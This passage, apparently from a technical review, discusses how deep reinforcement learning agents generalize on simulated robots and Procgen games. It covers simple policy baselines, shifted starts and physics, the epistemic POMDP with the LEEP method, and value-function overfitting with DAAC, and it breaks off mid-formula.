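Simulated robots are a standard test for deep reinforcement learning, and most of their tasks have no levels. The robot moves in a physics simulator such as MuJoCo. At each step, the agent receives a short list of numbers, mostly the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, and outputs a torque for each motor. It earns most of its reward by moving forward. Common bodies include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. Every episode runs in the same simulator and starts from nearly the same pose.

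Experimenters can test an agent that controls a simulated robot by changing the robot's starting position or the physics, and a failure means something different in each case. A new starting position doesn't change the best action in any given pose, so an agent that fails has probably had too little practice in the poses it now reaches. A heavier body or a slippery floor may change the best action in the same pose, and the agent's observations usually don't include mass or friction.

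### Simple policies on the standard tasks

A robot that only has to repeat one gait from one starting pose may not need a neural network. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried a linear policy, which computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus some random noise:

$$a_t = W s_t + b + \text{noise}$$

They also tried an RBF policy, which feeds random mixtures of the observations through sine functions and takes a weighted sum of the results. The table compares the final returns with published scores for neural networks.

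| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy came within 14% of the network's score on five tasks and far outscored it on Swimmer. The RBF policy beat the network on five of the six tasks, but on only three when the two simple policies' scores included the random noise in their actions. The network scores came from OpenAI's website and not from matched training runs, so small differences mean little.

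Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the observations from the policy. Each joint follows its own oscillator:

$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here *q*<sub>i</sub><sup>des</sup> is the target angle of joint *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub>, φ<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> set the size, timing and center of its swing. The phase θ<sub>i</sub> advances at one speed while the sine is positive and another while it is negative. A search algorithm tunes these numbers, about a dozen in all, using only the total return of each episode. The robot's movements are then fixed in advance, much like the button presses that the Brute stored for Atari games.

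A simple controller reads the joint angles and turns the target angles into torques. Each torque is proportional to the difference between the target and actual angles, minus a term that damps the joint's speed. The whole system therefore has some feedback, even though the policy sets its targets open-loop. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

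They compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which is popular in robotics. Each method had one million steps and ten runs.

| Task | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

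(PPO's figures for Hopper and Walker match down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

The oscillators beat PPO on three tasks, although PPO often trains on such robots for ten million steps or more. So a moderate score on these benchmarks isn't evidence that a policy reacts to the robot's state. But SAC scored more than four times as high as the oscillators on Half-cheetah, so a fixed rhythm of this kind can't explain the best scores.

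The trained SAC networks in this experiment did use their observations. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, or fixed its reading at zero or five, SAC's returns fell rapidly. A policy that replayed a memorized rhythm would have been unaffected, as the oscillators were. SAC did much better under noise if it had trained with noise on that sensor, which suggests that the network didn't need the reading but had learned to depend on it in ordinary training. Random pushes did hurt the oscillators, which can't recover from a fall.

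### Pushes and wider starts

The linear and RBF policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues reacted to the robot's state, but only close to their usual gait. The walker walked well from an upright start, but a small push could make it fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn back when the experimenters rotated it. The policies failed because their training had never included getting up or turning. Excess capacity doesn't explain the failures, since a linear policy has far too few weights to store many separate cases.

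Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore redesigned the tasks. In some training episodes, the walker began lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant began facing in random directions. Episodes no longer ended when the robot fell, and the robot received a small reward for standing at the right height or facing the right way. The researchers also changed some masses and motor strengths to make the tasks harder.

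They then compared three ways of training the hopper and the walker: ending episodes after a fall, letting episodes continue but keeping the narrow starts, and using varied starts. During the test, they pushed the robot for half a second and measured how far it traveled. They turned the swimmer's heading by up to 90 degrees. None of the agents had encountered these disturbances in training, and those trained with varied starts coped best. The hopper learned to get up and go back to hopping.

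The study doesn't separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of the new situations, but Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) do so in *Learning to Locomote*. They kept the physics fixed and drew each joint's starting angle from a fraction κ of its full range, so κ = 1 allows any angle the joint can reach. They trained some agents on the usual narrow starts and others on the wide starts, with ten runs per setting, and tested both groups on the wide starts.

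If *J*(A→B) is the return of an agent trained on starts A and tested on starts B, the narrow agent's total loss splits into two parts:

$$J(A{\to}A) - J(A{\to}B) = \underbrace{J(A{\to}A) - J(B{\to}B)}_{\text{harder starts}} + \underbrace{J(B{\to}B) - J(A{\to}B)}_{\text{lack of practice}}$$

With a narrow range of starting positions, the average returns were 3,422 for Ant, 2,808 for Half-cheetah, 2,300 for Hopper and 2,459 for Walker.

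| Robot | κ | Trained on wide starts | Trained on narrow starts | Loss from harder starts | Loss from lack of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 | 283 | 1,492 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 | 807 | −116 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 | 678 | 336 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 | 1,305 | 598 |
| Walker | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 | 100 | 1,715 |
| Walker | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 | 667 | 1,593 |
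| Walker | 1 | 585 | 10 | 1,874 | 575 |

At κ = 0.3, the walker's new starts are barely harder for an agent that has practised on them, yet the narrow agent loses about three-quarters of its return. At κ = 1 the narrow agent scores almost nothing, but most of that loss would remain even with practice. A test with very extreme starts can therefore look like dramatic overfitting when the task has mainly become harder. (The "harder starts" column also includes slower learning, because both groups trained for the same time.)

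The half-cheetah is the exception, since training on narrow starts did slightly better than training on wide starts, even when tested on wide starts. Reda and colleagues think the ant and half-cheetah settle into similar stable positions after falling, whatever pose they start in. That explanation fits the half-cheetah's results, but the ant still lost almost half its return without training on wide starts.

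### Training on a few random seeds

In those tests, the new starts came from a wider range than the training starts. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau asked whether agents also overfit when trained on only a few starts from the ordinary range. They trained agents on 1 to 100 random seeds and tested them on 100 others. A seed fixes the starting state and, in two of the tasks, the goal's location.

In Cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a bar. The agents for these tasks used a version of DQN. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to reach a point, and in Thrower, an arm has to throw a ball into a box. Those agents used PPO. The table gives average returns on the test seeds, where higher is better.

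| Training seeds | Cartpole | Acrobot | Reacher | Thrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 | −130.4 | −11.3 | −99.1 |
| 2 | 131.3 | −118.7 | −27.2 | −74.4 |
| 5 | 105.7 | −95.0 | −13.8 | −52.3 |
| 10 | 145.5 | −100.6 | −11.8 | −52.7 |
| 100 | 122.4 | −107.5 | −11.4 | −49.8 |

The effect is clearest in Thrower, where agents trained with one box location did badly on others, but training with five locations was almost as good as training with 100. In Acrobot, the gap between training and test scores closed at about ten training seeds. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found no overfitting in Cartpole or Reacher. However, the table has no scores for random play, so similar scores within a column could also mean that all the agents were equally mediocre. Each figure averages only five runs, which may explain the poor result for two seeds in Reacher.

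Ten seeds is far fewer than the thousands of levels that CoinRun agents needed. The starting states in these tasks are similar, and an agent's random actions take it through many other states even if it always begins in the same one. Agents needed more seeds for more complicated versions of the tasks. In ThrowerMulti, which has five boxes and a number indicating the correct one, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds. Cartpole agents also overfitted when they saw images instead of four numbers. On test seeds, they kept the pole up for only about 20 steps, however many seeds they had trained on.

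Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also trained their networks to predict the next state and reward. This made generalization worse, although learning how the environment works might be expected to help. A gap between training and test scores appeared in Reacher and grew in Thrower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a predictor trained on only a few seeds adds to the bias already present in the data.

They also adapted the random-reward test to continuous states. In Cartpole, they divided the pole's angle into three ranges and, with probability *p*, multiplied the reward in a range by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers. Agents could memorize the random rewards for one seed. With 100 seeds, agents mostly learned the original task and failed only when *p* was 1.

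Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute this to limited capacity, but the agents may instead have been unable to tell which seed they were playing. An agent in a maze sees the layout at every step. But in Cartpole, attempts from different seeds soon pass through similar positions, so an agent that sees only the current position can't easily tell which multipliers apply. Cartpole is also an easy test to pass, because an agent that keeps the pole up to collect random positive rewards does well on the original task too.

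Finally, they tested trained Thrower agents under new conditions, multiplying the starting state by a constant in some tests and adding random noise to the observations in others.

| Training seeds | Ordinary starts | Starts × 20 | Starts × 100 | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 | −106 | −115 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 | −69 | −106 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 | −64 | −94 |

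Training on more seeds helped agents handle new starting positions but helped much less with noise. At a noise variance of 0.2, agents trained on 100 seeds did almost as badly as agents trained on one seed did without noise. No agent trained with noise, so some of this loss may be unavoidable. The paper also lists changed dynamics as a possible test but reports no results for it.

### Physics inside and outside the training range

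In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) changed two or three physical parameters in each of four classic control problems (CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum) and two walking robots (HalfCheetah and Hopper). For the robots, these were motor power, torso density and joint friction.

Each task has a version with fixed physics, a random version and an extreme version. In HalfCheetah, for example, friction is 0.8 in the fixed version and from 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version. In the extreme version, friction is either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4, and the other parameters also lie outside their random ranges. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges so that an agent trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

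They measured success by a goal, such as walking 20 meters, because a heavier body can change the reward without changing how well the robot walks. For each algorithm they report three scores:

- Default: the success rate of agents both trained and tested on fixed physics.
- Interpolation: the success rate of agents both trained and tested on the random version.
- Extrapolation: the geometric mean of three success rates, for training on fixed physics and testing on the random version, training on fixed physics and testing on the extreme version, and training on the random version and testing on the extreme version.

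They compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for generalization, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns, here the worst 10%, so the agent trains on the settings it handles badly. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes with the same physics, so it can work out the current settings and adapt. The table gives average success rates in percent. The RL² agents used a recurrent network (one with memory), and the others used a feed-forward network.

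| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalize better than specialized ones. This is true for most combinations, but EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation score and beat plain PPO on extrapolation. The extrapolation lead shrinks from 11 points to 2 without Pendulum, where plain PPO never learned the fixed version. The RL² agents often failed on fixed physics too, so their scores reflect the difficulty of training them more than whether adaptation works.

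Scores differed widely between tasks. In CartPole, PPO scored 100% on interpolation and 86% on extrapolation. In HalfCheetah, it scored 95% and 39%, and in Hopper, 40% and 10%. Videos of HalfCheetah suggest one way that varied physics helps. Agents trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but harder to knock over.

None of these scores is a generalization gap in the usual sense. In the random version, the simulator draws new parameters for every episode, so the interpolation score is performance on the training distribution. The extrapolation score reflects both the agents' lack of practice on the test settings and any added difficulty of those settings, and two of its three parts come from agents trained on only one setting. Settings outside the training range can also be easier. In MountainCar, PPO scored 84% on interpolation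 and 90% on extrapolation, probably because many of the extreme settings give the car a much stronger push.

Moving an agent from simulation to a real robot also changes the physics, because no simulator models the robot exactly. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and their oscillators in a simulation of a cat-sized four-legged robot that left out the motors' own dynamics. SAC reached 0.81 meters per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, where its rapid, jerky commands were too hard for the motors to follow well. The oscillators reached 0.55 meters per second in simulation and 0.36 on the real robot. Raffin and colleagues deliberately didn't use the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator during training, so the result doesn't show how a carefully prepared SAC agent would do.

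### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Agents trained on one setting still do badly when the physics change. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained PPO for 30 million steps on the default versions of four MuJoCo tasks. They then tested it in 100 new settings, with two parameters scaled by factors between 0.1 and 3: torso mass and gravity for an inverted pendulum, and torso mass and floor friction for the other robots.

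They compared this agent with one trained by domain randomization, which uses many versions of the simulator (26 in this case). They also tested their own method, GERS, which trains only on the default version but adds a bonus to the reward. An evolutionary search adjusts the bonus to raise the agent's score in 25 other settings, but the agent isn't trained on data from those settings. The table gives average returns in the 100 test settings over five runs.

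| Task | PPO, default physics only | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Domain randomization roughly doubled the return for Hopper and Half-cheetah. A single policy could do far better than plain PPO in the same settings, so much of plain PPO's shortfall on those tasks must come from its narrow training. For Ant, the return rose by about a quarter, only slightly more than the standard deviation between runs.

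Usaratniwart and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GERS and the other methods after correcting for multiple comparisons. But no result could have passed, because with five runs per method their test can't give a *p*-value below 2/252, or 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. For the inverted pendulum and Hopper, every GERS run beat every plain PPO run, which gave that minimum *p*-value. GERS might beat plain PPO even without changing the reward, because a full search uses about 490 million further training steps and repeatedly keeps the best of 60 agents.

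With the two parameters scaled by up to 4.5, GERS agents usually coped when one exceeded the range used in the search, but performed much worse when both did.

Varied training has a more basic limit when the right action depends on something the agent can't observe. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* introduces tasks in which the same motor command can have opposite effects in different settings. As in Biedenkapp's example with two contexts, no fixed response to the current observation can be right in both. The paper's agent infers the hidden setting by learning to predict the effects of its actions, and it outperformed domain randomization by 58.1% on held-out tasks.

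The same idea can help when the hidden parameter is friction or gravity. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent that infers such parameters from its recent experience. On extrapolation tasks, the agent often beat others that were given information about the setting.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) argues that an agent trained in only a few settings cannot generalize zero-shot without some prior knowledge of how the physics can vary. Engineers often know the equations that govern a robot and are unsure only of the values in them, so the paper proposes building the form of the equations into the network or the training algorithm.

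## An image-guessing game: why the best policy on known levels can fail on new ones

A robot that can't observe the floor's friction has to act without knowing which physics apply. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent with limited training faces a similar problem even when it can observe everything. In a new level, the agent can see the whole screen, but its training may not have been enough to determine the right action. Standard training doesn't account for this uncertainty because an agent can learn the right action for every training level.

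### The guessing game

The main example is a game that is almost ordinary image classification. In each episode, the agent receives one picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing with ten possible labels, and guesses its label. A correct guess earns 0 points and ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. The return is therefore minus the number of wrong guesses.

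Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on the collection's test set. They gave DQN the result of every possible guess on every training picture in advance, so poor exploration can't explain its mistakes.

Each picture has one correct label, so the best policy on the training pictures is to give that label immediately. Randomness and memory don't improve on this. DQN learned such a policy, which picks one label per picture. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it makes the same guess all 20 times, because the picture doesn't change.

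They compared DQN with two other agents. One used DQN's first guess and, if that was wrong, then guessed at random. The other used an image classifier and tried the labels from most to least probable, without repeating any. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the test pictures.

The paper plots these results as curves, but the rules of the game show how large the differences can be. Suppose each agent's first guess is right for every training picture and for 80% of test pictures. (The 80% is only for illustration.)

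| Agent | Training return | Return when the first guess is wrong | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its guess (DQN) | 0 | −20 | −4 |
| Guesses at random after a mistake | 0 | −8.8 | −1.8 |
| Rules out labels already tried | 0 | −1 to −9 | −0.2 to −1.8 |

The agents in this example recognize clothing equally well. They differ only in what they do after a mistake, and that difference doesn't show up in their training scores. The experiment shows that DQN misses reward it could have earned. But Ghosh and colleagues programmed the two better strategies by hand, so their results don't show that another learning algorithm would discover them.

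### How many guesses each strategy needs

Suppose that, given its training, an agent should believe a new picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4. The table gives the expected number of guesses, including the correct one, if these probabilities are accurate and the game has no limit on guesses.

| Strategy | If it is a T-shirt | If it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
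| Always guess "T-shirt" | 1 | Never succeeds | Infinite |
| Sample 60% "T-shirt", 40% "coat" each time | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Guess "T-shirt", then "coat" | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Always guessing "T-shirt" is optimal when the picture is a T-shirt, but it never succeeds in the other 40% of cases. With the 20-guess limit, an agent that did this would use 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 guesses on average.

Sampling needs no memory, but it wastes guesses by repeating labels that have already failed. It also averages exactly 2 guesses whether the agent follows its 60/40 belief or tosses a fair coin. The best memoryless policy lies in between. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a thesis that includes the same research with its proofs, derives the rule

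$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(a \mid x, D)}$$

where *p(a | x, D)* is the probability that label *a* is correct for picture *x*, given the training data *D*. In the example, the agent should guess "T-shirt" about 55% of the time, for an average of 1.98 guesses. The advantage is larger when the agent is more confident. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rule gives 75% and 25% and needs 1.6 guesses, while sampling in proportion to belief still needs 2. Ruling out failed labels needs only 1.1.

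If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification, it should always choose the more likely label. It would be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it sampled.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues apply this to new levels in general. They start with a prior *P(M)*, a probability distribution over possible environments. Training provides evidence *D*, which rules out some environments and leaves the posterior *P(M | D)*. Each *M* includes the rules for every level, even those the agent hasn't seen. In the guessing game, each remaining *M* is a way of labeling pictures that agrees with all 10,000 training labels but may disagree with the others on new pictures.

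A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is one where the agent sees only part of the state. The *epistemic* POMDP is a POMDP whose hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. An episode works as follows:

1. Draw an environment *M* from *P(M | D)* without telling the agent which one it is.
2. At each step, let the full state be *(M, s<sub>t</sub>)*, but show the agent only *s<sub>t</sub>*.
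3. Apply the rules and rewards of *M* until the episode ends.

A policy's expected return is then

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where *J<sub>M</sub>(π)* is its expected return in environment *M*. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time if the true environment is a draw from the prior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best possible policy for new levels, given what the agent could have learned.

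In the guessing game, the agent sees the whole picture and is uncertain only about the rule that connects it to a label. More training pictures rule out more labeling rules, so this uncertainty shrinks. In Biedenkapp's example with two contexts, by contrast, the agent couldn't see the context, so training on more levels would not have helped.

The setup also resembles meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent for good average performance over a distribution of tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, explains that tasks in meta-reinforcement learning actually vary according to a distribution chosen in advance, while in the epistemic POMDP there is one true environment and the alternatives are possibilities the agent hasn't ruled out.

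### Why the highest training return can be the wrong target

Training return measures performance in environments where the agent has had a chance to learn the answers. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. If it looks through all the windows, it succeeds in 95% of zoos, whether or not it has trained in them. It can also read a picture of a map that marks the otters' enclosure. With enough practice, it reads every training map correctly, so using the map earns a higher training return. But if it can read only 80% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

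A policy can also be best in nearly every environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of environments and loses 200 points per step in the other 1%. Its expected reward per step is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so doing nothing, which earns 0, is better. Even choosing between the action and doing nothing with equal probability would halve the expected loss.

In another example, the best memoryless policy isn't optimal in either of two equally likely environments. Action A earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, action B does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. A memoryless agent should do nothing, since A and B each lose half a point on average. But an agent that could remember its rewards could try A once, learn from the reward which environment it is in, and then use the right action. It would lose half a point on average at the first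 step and earn 1 at every step after that.

Randomness can partly replace memory because it keeps an agent from repeating a mistake forever. Ghosh and colleagues describe an agent that sees a whole maze but keeps walking into the same wall. Keshari's greedy Procgen agents may have done the same.

However, the amount of randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty. Suppose a tree of corridors has ten left-or-right choices on each path, and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. An agent that reaches a wrong end returns to the start. The best memoryless policy picks left or right at random at the first choice and then keeps going the same way, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. An agent that chooses at random at every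 turn succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

PPO's entropy bonus doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* proves that the bonus can produce the best memoryless policy in games like the guessing game, but only for a particular set of beliefs. In other cases, such as the tree, adding randomness everywhere can be little better than acting at random.

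### LEEP

Calculating the posterior is impractical for a game with images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). The algorithm trains several policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and uses their disagreement as a rough guide to what those levels leave uncertain.

The selections come from sampling with replacement, so they overlap and some levels appear more than once. If LEEP draws 200 times from 200 levels, a selection contains about 127 different levels on average. The algorithm then combines the *n* policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

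$$\pi_{\text{comb}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

If three of four policies assign a 100% probability to going left and the fourth assigns 100% to going down, the combined policy gives each move a probability of 50%. A plain average would give left 75% and down 25%. If all four assign 100% to the same move, the combined policy does too. LEEP can therefore act randomly in some states and decisively in others, but its policies have no memory, so they can't rule out actions that have already failed.

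During training, LEEP also penalizes each policy for differing from the combination:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{comb}})\big]$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss, and *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is needed because good policies for separate selections may be impossible to combine into one good policy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy will do well if each policy does well on its own selection and stays close to the combined policy.

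The proof motivates LEEP but doesn't guarantee that it works in practice. The theorem about finding the best combined policy uses a slightly different penalty and requires α to be at least √2·*r*<sub>max</sub>/((1 − γ)²*n*), where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward in absolute value, γ is the discount factor and *n* is the number of policies. With four policies, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that minimum is about 3,500, but the experiments used α = 1.

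### Results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five runs per game. They chose Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball because earlier research had found large generalization gaps in these games. LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO with an entropy bonus in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, its test return was about the same but varied less between runs. LEEP's generalization gap was smaller in all four games.

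With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline, so adding training levels was not the only way to prevent it.

Further tests in Maze examined which parts of LEEP mattered. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so using several networks explains only part of the gain. Averaging the policies also worked less well than taking their highest probabilities. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* had used averaging in 2020, in a method that also trained policies on subsets of levels. Distral, a method for learning several tasks together, sped up learning on the training levels but didn't improve generalization as LEEP did.

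These results fit the theory, but the scores alone don't show that LEEP succeeds because it acts randomly where it is uncertain. Its penalty may also work as ordinary regularization, making each network less dependent on particular levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that its method, which relies on better exploration at test time, substantially outperformed LEEP in every Procgen game. It also describes Dodgeball as a game where all methods at the time failed, so LEEP's improvement there was over a weak baseline.

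### Where the argument has no force

If the same action is best in every environment that remains possible, an agent can take that action. In the guessing game, this happens when all the possible labeling rules give a picture the same label. More generally, an agent doesn't need to identify its environment if one policy is best in all of them. Zhang and colleagues trained maze agents on 10,000 levels, and these agents earned the maximum return on new mazes, so randomness or memory could have added almost nothing to their return.

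Ghosh and colleagues say that better networks can't fully solve the problem. This is true as long as a network still makes mistakes on new levels, but we can't tell from it how much of a particular gap comes from repeating mistakes rather than making them in the first place. If a network recognizes 99.9% of new pictures, its strategy for second guesses hardly matters.

Ruling out failed actions also doesn't help if the first mistake ends the episode, as it does when an agent touches an obstacle in CoinRun. Uncertainty can still be a reason to choose a safer route, as in the zoo. In the guessing game, how much an agent loses by repeating a wrong guess depends on the limit of 20 guesses. An agent that is 99% sure of one label, with the other 1% on a second label, needs an average of 1.19 guesses if it never changes its answer and about 1.18 if it samples with the square-root rule.

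The probabilities must be reasonably accurate too. The proof assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior, but nobody knows the right prior for a neural network learning a video game. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP's approximation crude, and it detects uncertainty only when its policies disagree. In ordinary CoinRun, for example, all four policies would probably learn to run right, so their combination would run past a moved coin, as a single PPO agent does.

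## Value functions that memorize levels

Even when the right action is obvious, an actor-critic agent such as PPO must also learn the harder task of predicting its future reward. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that learning to predict this reward can make an agent overfit. With a fixed set of training levels, the agent can improve its predictions by recognizing which level it is in. If the same network also chooses the actions, those choices may come to depend on the level's identity too.

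### One screen, one action, two values

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it gives a reward of 10 points. Two training levels start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the agent should move right in both. But one has a black background and takes a PPO agent 24 steps, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the opening screen has a higher value in the shorter level.

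The effect is easier to see with a bigger difference in length. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away in one level and 80 in the other, and the discount factor is 0.99. The values of the opening screen are

$$V_{\text{short}} = 10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.18, \qquad V_{\text{long}} = 10 \times 0.99^{80} \approx 4.48$$

If the network can't distinguish the levels and sees them equally often, its best single estimate is the average, 6.33. This is 1.85 too low for the short level and 1.85 too high for the long one, which gives an average squared error of 3.43. The network can remove this error only by distinguishing the levels, for instance by learning to predict 8.18 for black and 4.48 for blue. That rule is useless on new levels, because the color has no effect on the distance to the goal.

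The Procgen experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, which makes the two Ninja screens worth 9.76 and 9.51, so length alone matters less than in the example. Differences in difficulty probably matter more than length, since a level the agent completes half the time is worth about half as much as one it always completes.

The argument also depends on the agent seeing only part of the level. If the whole route is on the screen, a network can in principle estimate the distance from the image without memorizing anything.

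### How level-specific features reach the policy

Agents that learn from images usually have one encoder, a stack of layers that turns the image into a list of features. Two small output layers read this list. One produces the action probabilities and the other produces the value estimate. PPO trains all of these layers together to maximize

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = J_\pi - \alpha_1 L_V + \alpha_2 S$$

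where *J*<sub>π</sub> favors actions that turned out better than expected, *L*<sub>V</sub> is the squared error of the value estimates and *S* is the entropy bonus.

Both *J*<sub>π</sub> and *L*<sub>V</sub> change the encoder. If a feature for "black background" reduces the value error, training will tend to create one, even though the policy doesn't need it. The policy's output layer also receives that feature and may link it to whichever actions worked in the black training level. This would be the kind of observational overfitting that Song and colleagues described.

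Raileanu and Fergus add that the value error gives the encoder denser and less noisy feedback than the policy objective does. The value function may therefore strongly influence which features the encoder learns.

### Value error and the number of levels

To test the idea, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most Procgen games, agents with more training levels scored higher on new levels but had larger value errors at the end of training. In a single environment, one would expect better agents to have smaller value errors.

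This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values cause overfitting. A larger training set makes individual returns harder to memorize and gives the policy more variety to learn from, so it could produce both trends by itself.

In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly from the start to the goal, much as the true value does, although the screen didn't show how far away the goal was. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow this linear pattern. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the estimates for opening screens also varied less from level to level when agents had trained on more levels. An opening screen gives little information about a level's length, so widely varying estimates suggest that the agent recognized the levels.

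These results are good evidence that value functions memorize levels, but they don't show that the policy uses the memorized information. Raileanu and Fergus tried to test this by giving each of 1,000 game screens ten new backgrounds. The features and value estimates of ordinary PPO changed more than the features and predictions of their own agents, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods. Raileanu and Fergus consider that part of the test inconclusive, because several Procgen actions do the same thing.

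### DAAC and IDAAC

Giving the actor and the critic separate networks is the obvious remedy, but Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, found that PPO needed shared features to learn well on Procgen. A separate policy network learns only from the noisy policy objective, without the value error.

Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), uses separate policy and value networks and has the policy network predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is how much more return the agent can expect from taking a particular action than from following its current policy.

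In the example with 20 and 80 steps, suppose the agent waits one step before heading for the goal. Its return shrinks by 1%, so the advantage of waiting is −0.08 in the short level and −0.04 in the long one. The two advantages differ by only 0.04, while the values differ by 3.70. A network that predicts advantages therefore gains much less from recognizing the level than one that predicts values.

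The policy network, with weights θ, maximizes

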